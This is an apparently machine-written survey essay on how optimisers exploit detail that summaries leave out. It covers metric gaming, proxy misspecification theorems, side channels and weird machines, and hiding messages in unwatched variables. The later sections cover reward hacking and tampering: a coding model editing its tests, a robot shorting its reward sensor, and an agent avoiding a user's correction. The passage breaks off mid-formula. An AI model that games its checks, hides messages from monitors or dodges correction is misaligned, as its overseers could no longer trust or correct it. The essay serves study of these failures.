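# Exploiting what human abstractions leave out: one threat pattern across adversarial examples, reward tampering, metric gaming, side channels and steganography

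## What summaries leave out and how it is exploited

People deal with complicated systems through summaries that leave out most of the detail. A hospital manager reads a waiting-time figure, a programmer reads a chip's manual, and a viewer sees a photograph as a picture of a cat. Someone who knows about the missing detail, or an automatic search that happens upon it, can exploit it, and people who rely on the summary will not notice if the summary stays the same. This pattern recurs in fields that have mostly developed separately. Officials meet a target while the service behind it gets worse. Machine-learning systems raise their own reward by tampering with whatever produces it. Adversarial examples are images with tiny changes, often invisible to people, that make a program misread them. Computers leak secret keys through side channels, such as how long they take or how much power they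 draw. Steganography hides a message in, say, the word choice of a letter about the weather.

### Definitions and an example

The full state of a system, x, includes every detail. A summary, or abstraction, is a function f that assigns a description f(x) to each full state x. There are usually far more states than descriptions, so many states share one. All the states that share a description form an equivalence class. A discarded variable is anything in the system that can change while f(x) stays the same. An optimiser is any process that searches for states that score high on some criterion. It doesn't need a mind or intentions. Neural network training, natural selection, a hospital under a waiting-time target and a burglar looking for a way in are all optimisers.

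Suppose an inspector is responsible for ten storage tanks and receives one number a day, the mean of their ten temperatures:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) / 10

An operator can set nine of the ten temperatures at will and then choose the tenth to give the required mean. The readings can vary in nine independent directions without changing the mean the inspector sees. If the mean is 20 degrees, all ten tanks may be at 20, or nine may be at 10 and the last at 110.

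The operator can also use this freedom to send a message, by setting each of the first nine tanks one degree above or below 20 and adjusting the tenth to keep the inspector's average at 20. This gives 2⁹ = 512 patterns, so a confederate who reads all the thermometers can receive the answers to nine yes-or-no questions every day. A second, independent average would reduce the nine free directions to eight. The inspector would need all ten readings to remove them, and even then each reading summarizes a tank that may be hot at the top and cold at the bottom.

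### When an omission is harmless

None of this makes the mean a bad summary. If the tanks share one heating system, their temperatures rise and fall together, and the inspector can infer from the mean nearly everything that matters. Let Y be an outcome that someone cares about, such as a fire. The summary suffices for Y when

P(Y | x) = P(Y | f(x)) for every state x,

that is, when further detail about the state leaves the odds of Y where the description had already put them. If the equation really does hold for every state, then no search among states with the same description can shift the odds of Y, however clever the search. But experience seldom supports so much. What people normally know is that the equation has held, near enough, for the states they have come across, and an optimiser is free to look for the others.

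Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ then triggers a fault, and a computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program may still be able to construct one. Yudkowsky argues that the danger comes from selection rather than malice, because any process that systematically favours particular outcomes can push a system into states its designer never imagined.

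A summary can also predict well even though the discarded variables matter a great deal, provided that they come in a steady mix. For a description d, the ordinary odds of Y are an average over the states that share it:

P(Y | d) = Σ P(Y | x) · P(x | d)

The factor P(Y | x) describes the mechanism, such as how hearts, tanks or programs behave, while P(x | d) is only how often each state has occurred so far. A search that selects states for their effects replaces those frequencies with its own, so the old average no longer predicts the outcome, even though the mechanism hasn't changed.

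Total cholesterol is the standard illustration. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who know only the total and have no idea that it has two parts, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The figures are invented. In the example 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other, which gives four groups:

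| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 80% |
| high | high | high | 8% | 30% |

Among people whose total is medium, the risk is about 61 per cent, because the group with the bad combination is much larger. A doctor who predicts risk from the total will be right on average as long as the population doesn't change. But suppose the doctor prescribes a drug to bring patients' totals to medium. A drug that does this by raising HDL and lowering LDL leaves them with a risk of 10 per cent, and one that does the reverse leaves them with a risk of 80 per cent. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because "set the total to medium" does not specify which change to make. A randomised trial would not expose the problem, because it would measure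 the risk only for the drug tested and would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on the heart.

In a variant of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total. It is 10 per cent when the total is low, 30 per cent when it is medium, however that total is reached, and 80 per cent when it is high. The total is then an adequate summary for heart disease, and the doctor can safely ignore its parts. But HDL also causes another illness in the example, with a risk of 90 per cent when HDL is high and 20 per cent when it is low, so the two ways of reaching a medium total still carry very different risks of that illness. Whether a summary is adequate therefore depends on the outcome in question.

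The safe variant is also a special case mathematically, because it requires the two risks at medium to be exactly equal. A common assumption in causal inference, that variables are not independent through numerical coincidence, rules this out, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax it to allow the safe variant. Many systems, however, have a structural reason for the equality, so sufficient summaries need not be coincidences, and a good part of science consists in finding summaries of this kind.

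Thermodynamics is the great success among such summaries, and it has the same weakness. Jaynes (1992) points out in *The Gibbs Paradox* that a physicist describes a gas by a few quantities, seldom more than four, and that each description covers a huge class of arrangements of the atoms. Entropy measures the size of that class, so two experimenters who choose to observe different quantities can assign different entropies to the same gas without either being wrong.

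Jaynes then supposes that argon comes in two kinds, identical except that only one dissolves in "whifnium", an undiscovered element. Physicists today hold that mixing two samples of argon doesn't change the entropy, and all their measurements are consistent with this. A later experimenter who has whifnium, and a companion element that lets only the other kind through, can build pistons that extract work as the two kinds mix. For equal amounts, the work is nRT ln 2, about 1.7 kilojoules per mole of gas at room temperature. To an onlooker who knows of only one argon, the gas ends as it began while heat from the surroundings has turned entirely into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The experimenter who understands the pistons sees no violation, but could be fooled in the same way by a third person who knows that one of the two kinds is itself a mixture.

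After someone discovers whifnium, the old description remains correct for physicists who leave the pistons alone. Jaynes therefore restates the second law to cover only what people can reproducibly achieve by manipulating the quantities they have chosen to describe. He advises anyone who sees an apparent violation to look for a variable they have not been observing.

### Neglect and channel

The tank operator used the nine free directions in two different ways, and the difference affects what people can do about them. The first, neglect, occurs when the score omits something people value and the optimiser degrades it, as with the tank at 110 degrees. The second, a channel, occurs when a variable that nobody watches carries influence or information, as the pattern of single degrees did for the confederate.

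The best-known short statement of neglect comes from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in a contribution to the website Edge.org. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them, and Russell compares it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell gives no proof, but a small example shows the mechanism. A factory has 100 hours of labour to divide between production and maintenance, and its managers are scored on production. They score best by spending all 100 hours on production and none on maintenance. Maintenance falls to its extreme because it competes with production for the same hours. Without some such link,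 the optimiser would have no reason to change it, so Russell's qualifier "often" is needed. Later theorems on omitted attributes state conditions under which the loss follows.

A channel needs no competition for resources, and the variable that carries it may be worthless in itself. Nobody minds whether the third tank is at 19 degrees or 21. The obvious remedy for neglect is to work out what people value and add it to the score, but channels are harder to close this way because even a complete list would not include the last digit of a thermometer reading. Channels are also harder to notice afterwards. Neglect eventually causes visible damage, such as a burst tank or a broken machine, whereas a message may pass every day for years without damaging the tanks.

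To compare cases from such different fields, we have to ask who made the summary, who optimises, who or what responds to the discarded variable, and who is harmed. The third question is easily overlooked, but a discarded variable has no effect until something is sensitive to it. The difference between the two argons had no effect until there was whifnium, and the pattern in the tanks meant nothing without a confederate to read it. The answers also show how different the cases can otherwise be. With cholesterol, researchers made the summary, the optimiser may just be a drug company honestly trying to lower a number, the heart responds, and the patient is harmed. With argon, physicists made the summary, the experimenter with the pistons optimises, the pistons respond, and the only harm is that the onlooker loses confidence in the second law.

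### Weird machines and the hacker mindset

Computer security has the most exact account of how an attacker uses what a description leaves out. The account is known as "weird machines", a phrase that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk. Dullien (2017) formalizes it in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. A programmer has in mind an intended machine with a limited set of states and permitted moves between them. The program imitates that machine on a real processor, which has far more states. Dullien defines an abstraction map from the processor's states to those of the intended machine. As in any summary, many processor states map to the same intended state. Other processor states correspond to no intended state. Some of these are harmless intermediate steps between intended states, and the rest are weird states, which the programmer's description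 leaves out.

If an attacker can get the processor into a weird state, the program keeps applying its usual operations to contents they were not designed for. The attacker's further inputs then act as instructions to an unintended computer, called the weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the intended machine's security guarantees.

Dullien works this out on a toy program that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs and returns a secret only when given its password. Passwords and secrets are both 32-bit numbers, so an attacker should do no better than guess among about four billion possibilities. Dullien writes the program in two ways and lets the attacker halt it at any moment and flip one chosen bit of memory outside the registers (the processor's small working store).

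One version keeps its pairs in a linked list, where each entry contains the memory address of the next. The attacker stores a few pairs, waits for the victim to store one, and flips a bit in one of the addresses. The program then reads entries from the wrong position in memory. It accepts one of the attacker's own secrets as a password, then clears what it treats as a used entry, overwriting the victim's password with a bookkeeping number, 12. The attacker submits 12 and receives the victim's secret. The program never executes an instruction out of order, so a defence that checks the order of execution, as many do, would not have detected the attack.

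The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from end to end. Dullien proves that the bit flip gives an attacker almost no advantage against this version, because anything one attacker achieves with the flip, another could achieve without it in at most 10,000 extra exchanges, which is negligible compared with four billion. The proof covers what the program outputs after a single flip, but not how long the program takes to answer, which in this version depends on where a pair is in the array.

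The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen states the idea most broadly. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* (Gwern, 2012), since revised to include Dullien's paper, describes the hacker mindset as a kind of extreme reductionism. Users believe that a system consists of a few familiar things. The hacker ignores these, studies the many smaller parts that make up the system, and uses them to change it at will. A burglar can ignore the doors and locks that a hotel guest sees and cut through the plasterboard with a cheap knife. A guard takes a person with a piece of laminated plastic for an authorised visitor. A stage magician's audience believes it is following one coin when it has only glimpsed the surfaces of several, and the magician exploits its assumption that nobody would go to so much trouble over a trick. Side channels also fit this description, since measuring a computer's heat or current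 means working below the level of bits.

Gwern extends the account to optimisers that have no understanding of the system they are searching. Evolutionary algorithms and similar methods cannot use people's simplified model of the system, so they are slow at first, but they also cannot be misled by relying on it too much. They test candidates on the system itself and so find "reward hacks", ways of earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Expertise can be a handicap by comparison, because experts have more assumptions to set aside.

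The essay also makes a stronger claim, that such back doors "must exist unless carefully engineered away". Gwern's reason is that the properties people rely on do not exist at the lower level. An explanation of colour or smell in terms of atoms has to end in things that have neither, and an explanation of permission in terms of a computer's circuits has to end in currents that flow one way or another. Nothing at that level is forbidden, so any prohibition has to come from how someone has arranged the parts. Dullien's array is a small example of an arrangement that works, at least against a single flipped bit. It is less clear that "must" holds in general, because the absence of a property from the parts does not by itself give an optimiser a route it could find and use.

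## Metric gaming and omitted quantities

In the factory example, maintenance suffered because it competed with production for the same hours. Economists had a theory of this kind of competition well before machine-learning researchers needed one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage even where good measures of their output exist, when standard theory implied that employers should tie wages to results far more often. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and a bonus for one changes how much attention the others get.

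### Paying for measured work

One of their examples is the American dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents predicted that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests. In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test measures, and t₂ into higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The effort costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂) and brings the school a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The teacher does some of both kinds of work without any bonus. If the test contains no error, or the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured effort is

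α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more of each kind of work. C₂₂ is how fast teaching higher-order thinking becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how fast it becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more work on basic skills. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of t₂ the teacher gives up for each extra unit of t₁. The school should pay the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the displaced work is worth more, the best bonus is negative.

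The effect of a bonus for test scores depends on the sign of C₁₂. If the two kinds of teaching draw on the same energy, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus takes some effort away from teaching higher-order thinking. If work on basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus increases both kinds of teaching.

Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner who hires a builder. The builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and helpful advice, which the homeowner can't. They assume that a job done without any care is worth nothing, and that the builder is content to work up to some number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. Under these assumptions, the best contract contains no bonus for punctuality, even if the homeowner can measure punctuality perfectly.

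Suppose the builder will work 40 hours, and the value of the job is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. If the builder is paid a fixed fee and asked to split the time evenly, he or she will do so, and the job is worth 20 × 20 = 400. If the client adds even a small bonus for speed, every hour moved from care to speed earns the builder more for no extra effort, because an hour of one task is exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. The builder therefore spends no hours on care, and the job is worth zero. If the tasks were less alike, a small bonus would move only some of the hours.

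The theory fits some otherwise puzzling patterns of pay. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their outlet's sales revenue, while managers of near-identical company-owned outlets typically get no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the franchisee also owns the outlet's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, which a salaried manager with a large sales bonus would lack.

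### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

From 2001 the Department of Health in England gave each health service organisation a yearly star rating, which condensed about 50 kinds of target into one score. Managers of poorly rated organisations faced public embarrassment and a higher risk of dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the regime "targets and terror" and examine what it achieved.

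The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of patients on the lists had waited that long.

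According to official figures for 2004–05, 96 per cent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported this. The survey figure two years earlier was 69 per cent, so the service probably did get faster, though by less than the official figures suggested.

The way staff kept records may explain part of the gap. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly with time. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes, and such records show a spike at eight minutes, with few or no responses just after it. Services also differed widely in what they classed as life-threatening, from under 10 per cent of emergency calls to over 50 per cent.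 Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the building until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a twelve-hour limit on waits for a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and classifying them as beds.

The clearest case of neglect comes from a major hospital's eye department. The target covered the wait for a first appointment but not for follow-ups, which took up the same doctors' time. The hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, a figure Bevan and Hood think is probably too low.

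Bevan and Hood list four situations in which officials receive the same report of success. All may be well. The measured work may have improved at the expense of the unmeasured. Staff may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, as with the queues of ambulances, or they may have missed it and altered the figures. These situations form a single equivalence class, so officials could not tell them apart by studying the ratings. They would have needed a systematic audit, and there wasn't one. Partial studies found that between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed a target, but nobody can calculate from this how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Bevan later argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that the targets had brought real improvements in care and had replaced a system that rewarded failure.

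### When an incomplete score must do harm

The eye department shows that neglect can happen, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that it must happen under certain conditions. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). People value all of them, so utility U(s) rises with each. Because resources are limited, a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. No attribute i can fall below a floor bᵢ. The optimiser receives a proxy that rises with each of J attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the others.

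By Theorem 1, if an optimiser settles at some state s*, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its floor there. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be possible and would score higher, so the optimiser would not have settled at s*. The theorem confirms Russell's remark about unconstrained variables for the case in which they compete with the proxy for resources.

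Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, because these are the easiest to measure. Suppose that the floors are zero and that the site starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being. An optimiser that raises revenue and engagement together could then take the site through these states:

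| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy first takes the site to its best possible state, with all four attributes at 5, and anyone who compared proxy and utility up to that point would conclude that the proxy was good. After that utility falls, dropping by almost two points as the proxy gains its last 0.14. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a similar but more general result. A sufficiently capable optimiser causes catastrophe unless its proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want, but a suitable proxy can still improve on the present if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough.

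Theorem 1 doesn't by itself imply disaster, since an attribute's floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 concerns when the loss has no limit. Its condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states at least as good as u is compact. This means that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds exactly when, for every proxy that omits an attribute, optimisation will bring utility down to any given level, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

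An example with two goods, s₁ and s₂, each measured as a departure from today's level, shows what the condition does. The constraint is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0, and the proxy is s₁ alone. If utility is s₁ + s₂, an optimiser that wastes nothing can trade the second good for the first indefinitely, and utility stays at 0. The condition fails here because the feasible states with utility at or above any given negative level form an endless strip. If utility is instead −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), a shortage hurts far more than a surplus helps. Utility is then −2 today, about −148 at (5, −5), and about −22,000 at (10, −10).

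The main step of the proof resembles that of Theorem 1. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least u. If the floor permits, the optimiser can still lower an omitted attribute from that state and use what this frees to raise the proxy score. The resulting state scores higher on the proxy than every state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. An optimiser that pushes the proxy towards its maximum must therefore also bring utility below u.

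Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute yields less utility per unit of resources as the attribute increases, which is true of most things people want. The requirement on the floor is harder to meet. In the example, diversity on the website cannot fall below zero, and this limits the damage. The theorems also assume that nobody revises the proxy while it is being optimized.

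They also apply only to proxies that leave out an attribute entirely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report an objection by Neth that a proxy might instead depend on everything people value, but in too simple a way. They find conditions under which this kind of proxy can also be catastrophic. In a small example, an AI agent controls two switches at a railway junction, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a collision. The agent's values differ only in giving the collision 1.0, so strong optimisation leads to the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a test that tolerates disagreement about even one state will let some catastrophic proxy through. They do not show how often training would produce such a proxy.

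Adding the missing qualities to a score may also get harder as AI systems gain abilities. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents and argue that the number of qualities worth checking grows faster than the number of tools, because some qualities depend on how two tools work together. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If a fixed fraction of the pairs matters, and developers' spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers falls toward zero as tools are added. The argument assumes that each quality needs a separate check at some minimum cost. It would be weaker if a test of the finished work could cover many interactions at once.

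### Hackable rewards

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get their results from a shared constraint. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, do without one and ask a more modest question: could a change that improves the proxy ever make things worse? Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that it earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

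J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

They illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 on the proxy and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 3. The proxy reverses the true order, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. If the kitchen were worth only 2, any two rooms would be worth more than any one, and the proxy would never reverse the true order.

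Omitting a room altogether can be safe too. If all three rooms are worth 1 and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no reversal is possible. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. Roughly, an omission is safe in this example as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room in the score.

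Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. With the same values of 1, 1.5 and 2, a robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and does work worth 2, while a robot that always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom one time in five, scores 1.2 but does work worth only 1.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning all those that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial and gives all policies the same value.

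The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, where the rewards are the weights and later actions usually count for less. When these frequencies can vary continuously and two sets of rewards rank policies differently, there is always some small change in policy that raises one sum and lowers the other. This holds even among only the policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because the frequencies can still vary continuously.

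If the set of policies is finite, such as the set of all deterministic policies, one can gradually alter the true reward until two policies first tie, before any pair has changed order. Using this idea, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it, provided that at least two policies in the set behave differently. They also study simplifications, which give equal value to some policies that the true reward distinguishes but keep its ties and never reverse its order. A non-trivial simplification exists whenever all the policies in a finite set differ in true value, but may not exist if there are many ties. The construction is hard to use in practice because it starts from the true reward, which designers lack when they resort to a proxy.

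The definition is strict, "arguably too strict" according to Skalse and colleagues, because one reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, whether or not any search would find it. Some reversed pairs involve a policy with a low proxy score and a very high true value. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is most unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that its proxy would give no credit for this. The cleaning robot's proxy is hackable when the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, yet a robot with time for the whole house gets its best score by cleaning all three rooms, which is also truly best. It goes wrong if its battery lasts only long enough for either the kitchen or the other two rooms. A hackable proxy can therefore cause harm, but often the harm occurs only under a constraint. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse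 and colleagues, optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### Goodhart's law and selection on noise

People often call all of these problems Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes that the familiar version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is Strathern's generalisation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, not all of which involve a discarded variable.

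In adversarial cases, someone with other aims acts on the metric. One example is the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed or that had never varied before. Cobra breeding was such a cause, as was the freedom of ambulance staff to correct their own response times.

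Causal cases can occur without conflicting aims. The regulator acts on the metric itself, or on something that connected it with the goal, and this breaks the connection. For example, a teacher can raise everyone's marks without teaching them anything. The drug that brings total cholesterol to a medium level by the wrong route is another causal case, because it produces the right score but the wrong effect.

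In extremal cases, high scores take the system into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Sometimes this happens because the metric leaves out a variable, as when diversity on the recommendation site runs out. But it can also happen when the metric omits nothing that matters. Suppose a crop's yield depends only on the amount of fertiliser, first rising with it and then falling. A farmer who has seen only the rising part makes a mistake by expecting the rise to continue, not by leaving out a variable.

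Selection on noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, needs a different explanation. If a candidate's score is true merit plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread, then a candidate who scores 4 has an expected merit of only 2, because high scorers tend to have lucky errors as well as merit. Choosing that candidate hasn't depleted anything, and the highest scorer still has the highest expected merit. A more precise measurement would reduce the gap between score and merit, but a longer list of things people value would not.

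Selecting strongly for a proxy can make the goal worse if very large errors are common enough. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) summarise mathematical work on very strong selection by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. The outcome depends mainly on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the error, meaning the difference between the proxy and the goal. If they are more common in the goal, strong selection keeps working. As extreme errors become more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful, with harder selection lowering the expected value of the goal. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves many variables unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. But the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues say that nobody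 can determine how the error is distributed when nobody can write down the goal. That is a good reason for caution about strong optimisation, but it is equally a reason to doubt that anyone knows which case is the default.

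## Reward hacking and reward tampering

In a working reinforcement learning system, a camera, a test file, a grading script or a person at a screen produces the reward, and the program may be able to affect any of them. The usual account, however, describes a program that acts on a separate environment and receives a reward from outside. Designers tend to leave the parts that produce the reward out of their picture of the task, because they think of them as ways of measuring it.

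A program can hack its reward just by doing well on a badly chosen score, as the cleaning robot did when it skipped the kitchen. Reward tampering means altering the measurement itself. Anthropic compares it to an employee who breaks into the payroll system and adds a zero to their salary.

An agent can learn to cheat without knowing what a reward is. Suppose a coding model attempts a hard problem 10,000 times. In 100 attempts it edits the test and passes every time. In the other 9,900 it tries honestly and succeeds 1% of the time, or 99 times, so about half of the high scores come from cheating. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever came before a high score, and because editing the test always works, the model will do it in a growing share of attempts.

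### The corrupt-reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. In their model each state s of the world has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the robot observes:

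R_observed(s) = C_s(R(s))

C_s changes nothing in most states, but in the shower it turns every value into 1. The designers care about the true reward, but the robot learns only from the observed one.

Nothing in the robot's experience marks the shower as the faulty place. Suppose it can either bake in the kitchen, where it observes 0.8, or stand in the shower, where it observes 1. At least two worlds fit these observations:

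| | True reward in kitchen | True reward in shower | Observed in kitchen | Observed in shower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A: shower reading is false | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| World B: kitchen reading is false | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

If the robot spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, its average true reward is 0.8(1 − p) in world A and 0.2(1 − p) + p in world B. The two always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The robot's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible average reward, is 0.8p in world A and 0.8(1 − p) in world B. Splitting its time evenly is the safest choice, but still leaves a regret of 0.4 in either world, half of the worst possible.

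Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For every true reward function R there is an opposite one, 1 − R, and a corruption function that makes the two look the same to the agent. Unless the designers can rule out some kinds of corruption, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst agent.

Ruling out some kinds of reward corruption may not be enough. One set of assumptions is that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that most risky states have a reasonable true reward. In some environments that meet these assumptions, an agent that seeks the true reward and treats its observations only as evidence still does almost as badly as possible. With ten risky states, it can lose 0.9 per step out of a possible 1, because it has no data showing which readings are false.

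The robot can learn about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower. Suppose a world has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false readings. An agent that reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second can't tell whether the true values are (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If it can read both values from each state, and gets 0 and 1 both times, the true values must be (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states by majority vote. This works for broken sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is, but it would not work for a human judge who makes the same mistake everywhere.

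### Tampering as a causal path

The shower is already faulty when the robot arrives. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when an agent would have a reason to create such a fault. They draw a diagram of the agent's actions, the states of the world and the rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause it and the event raises its observed reward. The agent therefore has reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward.

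The designer intends a path from action to state to reward, as when the agent moves an object and the reward function registers the change. But the reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer. If the agent can alter that program, there is a second path from action to reward function to reward. A third path runs through the information the function receives, which the agent can alter by covering a camera, for example. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

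Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Its observed reward is

θ_D × (diamonds in the area) + θ_R × (rocks in the area)

The designers intend θ_D = 1 and θ_R = −1, but the stored values start out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. A user corrects them if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the stored values between −1 and 1. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, three kinds of agent end up as follows:

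| How the agent judges its plans | What it does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will observe | Sets both values to 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| By today's reward function, allowing for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| By today's reward function, ignoring later changes to it | Lets the user correct it and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

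The first agent is the standard kind. The second gains nothing by switching the tiles, because it judges every plan by the currently stored values. But it avoids the user, because it foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, which would be a loss by those values. The third plans as if nothing will change its later decisions, so it has no reason to seek or avoid a correction.

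This result depends on assumptions that a designer could easily overlook, such as the assumption that the stored reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If other parties could read the function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The analysis also concerns ideal agents that find the best plan, so it doesn't establish whether a particular trained model will find the second path.

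### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Language models seldom get their rewards from a physical sensor. The score comes from a model trained to predict human preferences, from another language model acting as judge, or from an automatic check such as a set of software tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer one explanation for hacking in all three settings, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. What people want from an answer depends on many features z, including its truth, tone and safety. The evaluator reduces them to a single score,

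e = C(z)

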